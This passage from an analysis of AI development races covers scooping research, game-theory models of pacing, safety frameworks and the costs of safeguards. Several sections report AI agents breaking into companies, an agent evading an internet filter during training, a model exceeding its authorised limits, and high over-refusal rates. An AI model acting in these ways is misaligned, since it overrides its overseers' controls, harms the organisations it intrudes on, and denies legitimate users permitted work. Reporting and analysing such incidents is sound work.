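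The argument is weaker for AI research. An AI company can use a new model in its own laboratory as soon as it finishes training, without persuading any outside customer. Slow adoption could therefore delay the economic and military effects of a lead while the lead kept growing. If it grew for long enough, the company might then have AI much better at designing factories and organising production, which could speed up adoption. So the case against a decisive advantage depends a good deal on whether research leads compound.

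Rivals could also act to close the gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum refer to a five-level security scale on which only the highest level protects a company from top-priority operations by the best-resourced states. They doubt that a few months of work could bring AI companies, which are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, to level 4 or 5. A state that stole a model's weights could catch up almost at once if it had the skill to run and improve the model. If it couldn't steal them, it might sabotage or bomb a datacenter.

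A company that expects a large prize therefore has a selfish reason to invest in security. Anthropic's six-week delay was partly meant to improve security. It shortened the company's lead but made what remained harder to steal. Other precautions, such as holding back a finished model for more tests, don't protect a lead this way, so a racing developer will probably be more willing to invest in security than to wait.

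Winning may also be worth less than racers expect because the winner has to be able to trust its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that misalignment could appear later, in systems more powerful than the first AGI. A government that feared this could not safely give its AI control of an army or an economy. If it had won the race by cutting back on safety research, it would have good reason not to use the enormous advantage its AI could in theory provide.

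Most of these doubts assume that rivals have time to respond, so they are less reassuring if research speeds up many times over. But if AGI gives nobody a decisive advantage, coming second is much less frightening because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, the winner could not dominate all the other nations together, and they might catch up in time.

### How much scientists lose by coming second

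Nobody has measured whether AI developers overestimate the prize for coming first, but the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein have measured this for scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists compete to be the first to publish a structure and fear being "scooped" by a rival.

Structural biology has unusually good records of races to publish first. Before a team can publish a structure, it has to deposit it in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps the data hidden until around the time of publication, usually two to six months later. If a second team deposits the same structure during that period, both must have found it independently. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017 and compared outcomes for the winners and losers. The comparison comes close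 to isolating the effect of coming second, because the losers had already finished their work and it was hard to predict which team would win from its experience or reputation.

The papers that lost a race received 21% fewer citations than the papers that won, or about 44% of the total for both. The losing papers were nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals, but 85% were still published somewhere.

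Hill and Stein then asked 822 scientists in the field to imagine that a rival had scooped them. On average, the scientists expected to receive 59% fewer citations than the winner, nearly three times the real penalty. They also thought they would have a 67% chance of publishing the paper at all.

The survey described a race to publish in *Science*, one of the most prestigious journals, so respondents may have imagined higher stakes than an average race has. Hill and Stein checked this by looking at the most similar races in their data, and found that the scientists' mistake was larger there. The losers of those races received only about 14% fewer citations, and 98% of them published.

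The scientists also estimated a 27% chance of being scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it, compared with 8% in similar cases in the database. This comparison is less certain because Hill and Stein counted only rivals who had solved nearly the same protein, while a scientist might feel scooped by a paper on a related question.

Losing still does some lasting harm. Scientists who had lost a race received 20% fewer citations for their later work, and newcomers who lost received 34% fewer. Reputation also mattered, since a little-known team that beat a well-known one got only 46% of the citations. If customers treat AI companies the same way, a famous company could come second to a little-known one and still earn more.

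Hill and Stein also looked at teams that were still working when they learned they had lost. Those that carried on usually took longer. They added further structures to their papers, wrote more about what the protein does, and often used the winner's published structure to help solve their own. A runner-up in AI can likewise learn from the leader's product and build something different, instead of rushing out an unfinished copy.

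### What the fear of a rival does to the work

Fear of being scooped also makes the scientists' work worse. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the same database to compare proteins that many scientists wanted to solve with proteins that few did. The database records how well each structure fits the experimental data and how fine a detail the experiment captured, so they could compare quality without relying on opinion. They estimated each protein's importance from facts scientists knew before starting, such as which organism it came from.

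Teams finished the most important structures more than two months sooner than the least important ones, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. Important proteins may simply be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups that were assigned to solve a wide variety of proteins and cared less about publishing first. Those groups took slightly longer over important proteins, and their quality fell much less. After subtracting the differences seen in these groups, Hill and Stein estimated that competition cut working time by more than four months and quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

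They also ran an experiment that changed only what scientists believed about competition. They asked 309 structural biologists how long they would spend finishing an imagined project. Some read that the chance of another team working on something very similar was below 10%, and others read that it was above 90%. The first group's answers averaged 17 months, and the second group's averaged 11. Scientists who expected a rival also planned slightly fewer checks. Their overall index of planned checks was 3.4% lower, and their measures for repeating the main experiment or adding new ones were 5% to 10% lower.

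Hill and Stein put the same questions to scientists in other fields, from ecology to optics, and received 8,237 complete answers. Believing in a rival shortened the planned work in every field and reduced the planned checks in nearly all of them. Most of the scientists they contacted didn't reply, and people may act differently in a real project. But the experiment supports the main point about mistaken beliefs, since there was no rival in either version of the question.

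Later teams that solved the same protein's structure again recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to competition. But they usually had to start over with a new experiment, which cost more than careful work the first time would have. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971.

The comparison with AI is weakest on repair, because a second team can replace a poor protein structure but nobody can undo a catastrophe. A reduction in checks that costs biologists money could therefore do much more harm in AI, even if it were the same size.

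Solving one protein structure doesn't help a biologist solve the next one faster than everyone else, so the 21% penalty is a poor guide to what an AI company would lose by coming second if research leads compound. AI developers also know who their main rivals are and can test the models they release, while biologists often learn of a rival only when its paper appears. Developers may therefore know better than biologists how close the race is, but they have no better way of knowing what second place will be worth, because nobody has reached AGI yet.

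The effect of the belief carries over from these studies. People who think a rival is about to overtake them plan to finish sooner and check less, whether or not the rival exists.

### Talking a race into existence

Although the biologists' fear created no rivals, fear can create them in a contest between companies or governments, because each side watches what the other says and does. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could bring about the race it describes.

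For this to happen, each side must prefer restraint as long as the other is restrained. Suppose two developers each value the outcome at 3 if both hold back and at 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A developer that is sure what its rival will do does best to do the same. With these values, racing becomes the better choice once a developer thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to race. A speech that raises this estimate from 40% to 60% is enough to make it race, even if the speaker did not intend to race. Its acceleration then gives the other side good evidence that a race has begun.

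Talk has no such effect if a developer would rather race even against a restrained rival. Supporters of racing usually describe the contest this way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum disagree, arguing that an actor's own conduct affects whether its opponents race. That may or may not hold for states, but companies have already shown some restraint. Anthropic delayed a training run without any rival agreeing to do the same, which is hard to explain if a developer always gains by going faster.

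People who talk about an AGI race may benefit from doing so. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI has argued that regulations such as those on the use of copyrighted material would hurt America's chances in a race with China. The company may have believed this, but it would also have benefited commercially from looser rules. Officials who hear such warnings from companies that stand to gain the most should look for independent evidence of how close the rival is.

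### Would better information calm developers?

Hill and Stein hope their findings will reassure scientists who worry too much about coming second. They didn't test whether learning the true figures changes what scientists do, but the hope is reasonable for biologists, who greatly overestimated the penalty.

For AI developers, the effect would depend on what they learned. Evidence that second place is worth nearly as much as first would reduce the incentive to hurry. Evidence that a rival is only a month behind could increase it, as Armstrong and colleagues found in their model when teams could see each other's capabilities. In Hill and Stein's experiment, scientists likewise planned to work faster when they learned that a rival was likely. Learning that a rival is far behind should help a developer slow down, but the rival may then hurry.

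The same fact can also have both effects. A chief executive who sees that the top model changes every seven weeks might conclude that the prize for being first is small, so losing the top place for a while does little harm. Another might conclude that any lead is too short to make a pause safe.

Most public information about AI competition is about which developer is ahead. Organisations such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis rank new models within days or weeks. There is much less information about how much revenue a company loses when a rival overtakes it, how many customers return when it catches up, or how much of a research lead remains after the rival's next release. Companies could collect much of this from their own records. If falling behind has hurt them less than they feared, they would have a reason to spend more time on safety.

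## Do competing developers restrain themselves?

AI developers restrained themselves several times in 2026, but only for weeks or months, and usually after something had gone wrong. OpenAI stopped parts of its training twice and shelved a new model. Anthropic held one model back for about four months and put off training another. Neither company slowed down long enough to stop competing, and both released stronger models in the same months.

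### Promises that depend on rivals

The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will use if a model has them. Several let the developer take fewer precautions if its rivals take fewer. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm first that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework has fewer conditions and lets Google decide whether to follow its own protocols based on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

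In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. A version from October 2024 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without similar safeguards, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

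The argument for such clauses is reasonable. Once a careless rival has released a dangerous system, a careful developer protects fewer people by holding back and still loses customers. But the clauses let the least careful developer lower everyone else's standard, and each company has an interest in concluding that its rivals are careless. Anthropic's change also limits the pause to when a developer has a long lead and would lose the least by stopping. The leading companies are usually a few months apart at most, so the exception to pausing may apply most of the time.

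A developer can also promise to slow down if its rivals do. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post hostile to Anthropic, describes a pledge from June 2026 that applied only if every rival did the same, and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept". That criticism is fair if one rival is certain to refuse. Otherwise, such a pledge gives rivals a reason to slow down that an unconditional one doesn't, because they have to slow down to get the developer to do the same.

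### What the companies did

According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This delay was the longest of the year and came before that summer's incidents became public.

OpenAI's pauses began after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in its unreleased Astra model, and had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August, the company announced that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. This stage of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and the pause covered training meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its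 largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to selected customers.

Anthropic reported its own pause on 31 August. It had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside firms and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability gains.

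On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, wrote that the company stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. News broke on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised.

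Anthropic's six-week delay was the last of these steps. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei announcing the delay on 30 November. According to the Spanish-language Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and planned to add more than 100 others, including leaders of its capability research. Amodei presented these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

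OpenAI's rivals did not hold back releases to match its pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause and ten days after Amodei's essay on slowing down. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, although it restricted access at first. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Companies prepare releases months ahead, so these dates don't show that anyone sped up to exploit the pause. OpenAI lost little ground, since its GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Anthropic's best model by November.

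### Why they paused

OpenAI's pauses are the easiest to explain, because each followed an incident or a worrying test, and the company tied its restart to better safeguards. A developer whose agents have broken into another company has to think about lawsuits, regulators and customers, so it would have reason to stop even if it cared only about profit. These pauses are good evidence that a developer will stop when its own systems visibly misbehave, but much weaker evidence that it would stop because of a danger that had not yet appeared.

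Anthropic's delay looks more like that second kind of restraint. Amodei wrote that no security or safety incident had caused it and that the company acted "proactively". But Anthropic had already seen what could go wrong with its own models. KTVU notes that the company had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and announced in July that Claude had hacked three organisations.

The commercial explanation begins with the timing, since Amodei announced the delay eleven days after Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. The listing raised $81 billion, making it the largest initial public offering on record. Tech Trenches argues that the company turned a fact it had already disclosed into publicity. Anthropic's registration document, filed on 26 October, had listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow the company compared with its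 competitors. The shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement.

Some of this argument is weak. An announcement after the offering could not have raised the price at which Anthropic sold its shares, and Tech Trenches acknowledges that funds tracking an index had to buy the stock that same day. A false statement in a registration document also carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes Anthropic moved something. Its better point is that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training start. Anthropic might have planned to begin in November, or it might have lacked the chips to start before January anyway.

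The three explanations are compatible, since better security protects a company's lead, reassures investors and makes it harder for a reckless group to steal a dangerous model. It is more useful to ask whether a company accepts precautions that put it at a disadvantage than to ask about its motives. By that test, the strongest evidence of restraint is the four months without Mythos, which delayed sales, and the transfer of staff from capability research, which slows later models. Both rest on Anthropic's own account.

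Even a sincere delay can be much too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that Anthropic's plans are a step in the right direction, but that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. If that is right, a company would have to delay for far longer than its lead, and it would fall behind unless its rivals slowed down as well.

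### When two firms would hold each other back

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety, which includes alignment research and society's preparedness, sets a threshold that rises at a fixed rate between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below this threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike at any time and would end both firms' profits for good.

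If the leading firm is already above the threshold when it pauses, its existing models remain dangerous until safeguards catch up with their capabilities.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch each other and change speed in response, unlike the players in Tan's model, who each expect the other to deploy. One firm's restraint can therefore lead to the other's, depending on the hazard and on how much profit each firm gains from progress. A firm's profits grow at rate α when it races and shrink at rate β when its rival races. Safety progresses at speed *g*.

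Suppose α is 40% a year, β is 30% and safety improves at half of full speed. These round numbers are illustrative and do not come from the economists. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow by 5% a year and there is no danger. Racing together therefore adds five percentage points to each firm's growth, which is worthwhile only if the hazard is below 5% a year.

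A firm has more to lose by slowing down if its rival will race regardless. Suppose the firm is slightly ahead, exactly at the safety threshold. It can keep both firms out of danger by moving at half speed until the rival catches up, but it gives up half of its 40% growth and never regains the lost ground. Slowing down while the rival races is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 20% a year.

These two comparisons give Fudenberg and Koh's main result:

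- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), here 5% a year, the firms race, and no agreement to keep pace with safety would last.
- If it is between 5% and 20%, either outcome can last. Each firm paces if it expects the other to do so, and races if it expects a race.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, here 20%, pacing can last but a permanent race cannot, because a firm slightly ahead would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that kept racing.

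The example assumes that the hazard is the same however far the firms are above the threshold. If the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would give a race starting at the threshold the same value.

In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about by slowing down on its own. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the leader paces until its rival catches up, finds that the rival keeps racing, and then races too. This gives the leader a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start, and even that 1.5% loss is enough to make it race.

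A larger advantage from being ahead widens the middle range. Suppose α rises to 80% and β to 70%, so that joint progress is worth as much as before but a lead over the rival is worth more. The lower limit stays at 5%, while the upper limit rises from 20% to 40%. At hazards between 20% and 40%, such as 30%, a firm that would previously have slowed down even against a racing rival now slows down only if it trusts the rival to do the same.

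Delay makes restraint harder too. Fudenberg and Koh find that if capabilities are already far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to danger in the meantime. Companies that wait for overwhelming evidence of danger before agreeing to slow down may therefore find that slowing down is no longer in their interest.

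The model has only two firms, and both know where the threshold is and how large the hazard is. Real developers have no such measurements. If one puts the hazard at 2% a year and the other at 15%, the first sees no reason to pace, even if the second is willing. On the other hand, the firms in the model ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that a firm that counted some of this harm would find pacing easier to accept.

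### A lead that nobody can see

AI companies finish and use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh account for this delay by letting each firm see its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys its AI system. A firm that has promised to pace can then race in secret. If the lag is six months and safety improves at half speed, the firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival can respond. It keeps that lead if both race from then on.

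In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. With growth rates of 40% and 30%, a hazard of 6% a year and future profits discounted at 12% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of about 11 months. With growth rates of 80% and 70%, the maximum falls to less than five months, because a secret lead is worth more. A firm that expects a large prize therefore needs to find out much sooner what its rival is doing before it can safely slow down.

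When a careful developer holds back a finished model for more tests, its rivals go longer without seeing what it has, and they may think it is using the model to build the next one. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capability research might calm that fear, but only if outsiders could confirm that the company had waited.

Embedded evaluators could supply some of the missing information. Under Amodei's September plan, outside assessors, possibly from the research organisation METR, would work inside a company, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment, and by late November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

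An evaluator inside Anthropic could see when pretraining began, which models the capability researchers were using and how many people had actually moved to safety work. That would answer most of Tech Trenches' complaint that nobody can check the dates. Evaluators might also reveal incidents sooner. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*.

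Rivals can trust each other only if the information reaches them, though, and an evaluator who reports only to the host company's managers doesn't shorten the lag. Publishing everything could backfire, because a leader who learns that a rival is close behind may take fewer precautions. This happens in Armstrong and colleagues' model, although the teams there choose their safety levels only once and can't reward each other's restraint later. A sensible compromise might be for evaluators to confirm publicly whether a company has kept to an agreed pace, without publishing detailed scores for its unreleased models.

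### One careful firm among three

Without an agreement, a developer can still slow down alone to try to reduce the danger. Gan estimates the effect with the model in which three racing firms each spend half their computing power on capability research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one firm cuts its share to 0.06%, the level that a common rule would set for all three, its rivals cut theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three firms made the same cut, the chance would fall to 6%. The single firm therefore achieves 27% of the reduction that the common rule would.

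| Careful firm's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one firm slows | Risk if all three slow | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals slow down a little because the careful firm has almost dropped out of the race. Each rival now has nearly an even chance of winning instead of one in three, so each has more to lose in a catastrophe, and a month's head start raises its chance by a smaller proportion. By Gan's formulas, the threshold for a month's delay to be worthwhile falls from 8.3% to about 7.5% for each rival.

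The careful firm's chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1%. Its chance of surviving rises from 25% to 43%, but its expected value still falls by about a fifth, so a firm that considered only its own value would not be this careful.

A six-week delay has much smaller effects. It lowers the careful firm's chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points. It also removes a third of the hazard that the same delay by every firm would remove, which lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 74%. With the prize Gan assumes, rivals don't respond to a small amount of restraint. If the prize were smaller relative to the rest of a company's value, they would speed up.

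The firms in Gan's model respond only to changes in their chances, so none of them copies a rival's good example. Amodei's case for acting alone depends on rivals doing so. In his November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this happens but objects that Anthropic's method draws its rivals into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence.

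The autumn's events partly support both. OpenAI promised within days to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, but when Anthropic announced its training delay, no competitor had agreed to match it. Hosting evaluators takes some staff time and reduces a company's privacy, while a delay reduces its lead. Companies may readily copy a practice that helps with recruitment and doesn't slow them down. If so, Gan's estimate would still hold for the precautions that matter most in a race.

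### What the White House Accord adds

The nearest thing to a joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

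- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who makes the same check
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

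The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. The text says that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." It includes no penalties and doesn't limit how fast a company may develop its models.

Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each firm still gains as much as before by arriving early. Even if audits pushed companies to do more for safety, the companies might respond by going faster. In Gan's model, when every firm raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, racing firms raise the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%, which is all they have left. Greater safety removes some of the danger that delay would have removed, so each firm has less reason to wait. Making safety research a quarter more productive has a similar effect. The risk would fall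 from 75% to 63% if firms kept their speed, but they speed up and it falls only to 66%.

The best reply is that these figures still show a large benefit. With a quarter of all computing power going to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6% even though the firms race harder. That is a bigger improvement than one firm achieves by almost stopping its capability research. An accord that achieved this would be worth having even if it didn't slow anyone down. But the signatories did not commit to any particular amount of safety work, and Gan's model doesn't estimate how much audits would add.

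Audits could also help bring about a slowdown. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that keep to the threshold can move faster and give up less growth. If safety improved at three quarters of full speed instead of half, the two limits in the example would fall from 5% and 20% to 2.5% and 10%. In Gan's model, no speed is free of danger, so more safety work only makes racing less dangerous. Audits are therefore more likely to slow a race if they help companies agree on how fast they can safely go.

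Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the commitments should give people more confidence that each company's technology will work as intended. Whether they also give rivals more confidence in each other depends on details that the companies left open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories didn't choose a common auditor or testing method, or promise to publish the results. Each company can hire its own auditor, who doesn't need the same access as an employee and doesn't have to check how fast the company is developing AI. OpenAI could pass such an audit without Anthropic learning whether OpenAI had started training its next model.

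## How costly can a precaution be before a racing developer drops it?

A developer that expects a large prize may spend a lot of money on a precaution, but it will give up very little time for one. A safeguard that costs $500 million a year costs the same however large the prize is. A delay that lowers the developer's chance of winning by one percentage point has an expected cost of $100 million if the prize is worth $10 billion, and $10 billion if the prize is worth $1 trillion.

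### What a developer gives up

Besides taking time, precautions can use computing power, make models less useful, occupy staff and expose secrets. A monitor that checks an AI agent's actions runs on chips that could otherwise train a model or serve customers. A model that refuses dangerous requests will also refuse some harmless ones. Engineers who are securing a datacenter can't work on the next model. Outside assessors may learn how a company trains its models or how capable its unreleased models are.

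A company can protect some of its secrets by controlling how assessors work. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover a secure on-site environment, conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and the publication of results.

Some of a precaution's other burdens also cause delay. For example, monitoring slows capability research if it takes chips away from that research. In Gan's takeoff model, quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its pace. If monitoring increased the computing power needed for all capability research by 20%, Gan's formula implies that takeoff would last about 19 months instead of 18. An overhead of 1% would add less than two days.

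A developer can avoid the delay by instead taking the chips for safety research from those that serve its customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two sources of chips and finds that taking them from customers doesn't affect the timing of new capabilities. Customers get less service, so the developer may lose revenue and some of its commercial lead. A developer that cares mainly about its research lead should still prefer this to a delay.

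### A firm that waits alone

In Gan's contest, each month of head start multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by e^0.075, or about 1.08. Three evenly matched firms each have a 33.3% chance of winning. If one of them arrives a month late, its odds against each rival fall from 1 to about 0.928, so its chance of winning falls to 0.928 ÷ (0.928 + 1 + 1), or 31.7%. If it arrives six weeks (1.5 months) late, its chance is 30.9%. With a prize of $100 billion, a one-month delay costs the firm about $1.6 billion on average, and a six-week delay costs it about $2.5 billion.

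These figures are only illustrations, and the same delay reduces a firm's chance of winning more in a more decisive contest. If each month of lead multiplied the odds of winning by e^0.15, or about 1.16, a firm six weeks late would have a 28.5% chance. If each month doubled the odds, it would have a 15% chance. A developer that expects research leads to compound has reason to fear a contest more like the second.

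In Gan's model, a six-week pause delays a firm less if it comes early, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. A firm that stops all capability research for the first six weeks of takeoff loses the weeks when it had the fewest chips, so it finishes only about two and a half weeks late and has a 32.4% chance of the prize. The same pause just before the end makes it nearly six weeks late. However, the early pause gives safety researchers only two and a half extra weeks before the most capable models arrive.

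Suppose three firms each cause a third of the total hazard, and one of them could take a precaution that would make its own AI completely safe but make the firm reach AGI later. Gan's payoff formula gives the longest delay that would be worthwhile for that firm, if its rivals don't change their behaviour and the prize is three times the value of a surviving firm without the prize.

| Chance of catastrophe without the precaution | Chance with it | Longest delay worth accepting | Longest delay if the contest is twice as decisive |
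|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60% | 19 months | 10 months |
| 25% | 17% | 3.5 months | 1.8 months |
| 10% | 7% | 1.3 months | 0.7 months |

At a 10% risk, the firm would wait less than six weeks to remove all the danger from its own AI. Real precautions remove only part of the danger, so it would wait even less time for them. The acceptable delay depends more on the estimated danger than on the strength of the competition. A developer that puts the risk at 75% would wait more than a year and a half to remove all the danger.

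If all three firms had to take the precaution together, waiting would only postpone their gains. At a 10% risk, they would then do better to wait up to three and a half years to make AI completely safe than to go ahead without the precaution.

### What safeguards have cost so far

Some of the most precise public figures are for misuse classifiers, programs that check conversations with a model and block dangerous content. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first version raised computing use by 23.7% and wrongly blocked an extra 0.38% of harmless queries, or about one in 260. The next version runs a check that needs very little computing power on everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding classifier. It adds about 1% to computing use, and in a month of real use it refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or one in 2,000. *Constitutional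 Classifiers++*, the paper on the new version, reports that this version needs a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier design that examined whole exchanges.

An overhead of a few percent can cost a lot of money. According to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that had gone to serving customers, an overhead of 23.7% would have cost about $1.2 billion in the quarter, and an overhead of 1% about $50 million.

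A low average refusal rate can hide how often a model refuses specialists. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how well AI models screen biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37.6% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%. Sonnet refused only slightly more of the toxins than Opus did, so its extra refusals added little protection. These rates come from test sequences rather than ordinary use, but a biologist who faced Sonnet's rate at work might well switch to another developer's model.

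Monitoring a company's own AI agents can cost more than screening its customers. OpenAI expanded this monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) puts the overhead at about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026) reports that the overhead applies only to the monitored work and that OpenAI won't bill customers for it. OpenAI also expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

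Interruptions from screening AI agents' actions may be rare. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic screens every action its research agents take on its main internal platform. In August the screening blocked about one decision in 47,000. Human reviewers received about 50 high-priority cases a week, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

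How long developers spend testing models before release is harder to establish. Anthropic reports more than 1,700 hours of adversarial testing for its new classifiers, which is about 42 working weeks for one person. Ten testers could do it in a month, so hours of work are a poor measure of delay. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's stricter evidence requirements and new safety cases (documented arguments that a system's risk is acceptably low) "slow the pace of model releases". Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months, but that was an unusual decision about one model.

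Pauses in training are easier to date. OpenAI wrote in August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", which included the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the Hugging Face attack had probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million in computing power. If the pause delayed OpenAI by two weeks in the three-firm contest, with a prize of $100 billion, the delay would cost it about $800 million, more than fifty times the highest estimate for the investigation.

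Soni reports that safety research took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July, and 12% of the computing power used for research carried out by AI. The true shares may be higher, because when work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. Computing power is also an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people. Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to change if developers coordinated on pacing.

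### Which precautions survive a race

Developers want some precautions anyway. A company that protects its model's weights from theft is protecting its lead, and a company whose agents are reliable can sell them for more important work. But each company will take these precautions only as far as its own purposes require. The theft of a dangerous model could hurt millions of people outside the company. Customers will notice an agent that often deletes their files, but they can't easily notice a fault that appears only when a much stronger model has a chance to escape control.

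Other precautions slow a developer down so little that it needs only a small reason to adopt them. Examples are classifiers that use 1% of computing power and screening that stops one decision in 47,000. Developers still need some reason, because each company benefits when its competitors take precautions and would rather not take them itself. Grey and Segerie (2025) describe this temptation in *The AI Risk Spectrum* and add that customers struggle to judge how safe an AI system is. Fear of lawsuits or pressure from employees may be enough to justify a 1% overhead, but probably not a six-month delay.

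A racing developer is likely to skip long delays unless its rivals accept them too. Constantin reports that when OpenAI described its pause in August, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic later disclosed a pause of its own, but both companies' pauses lasted only weeks.

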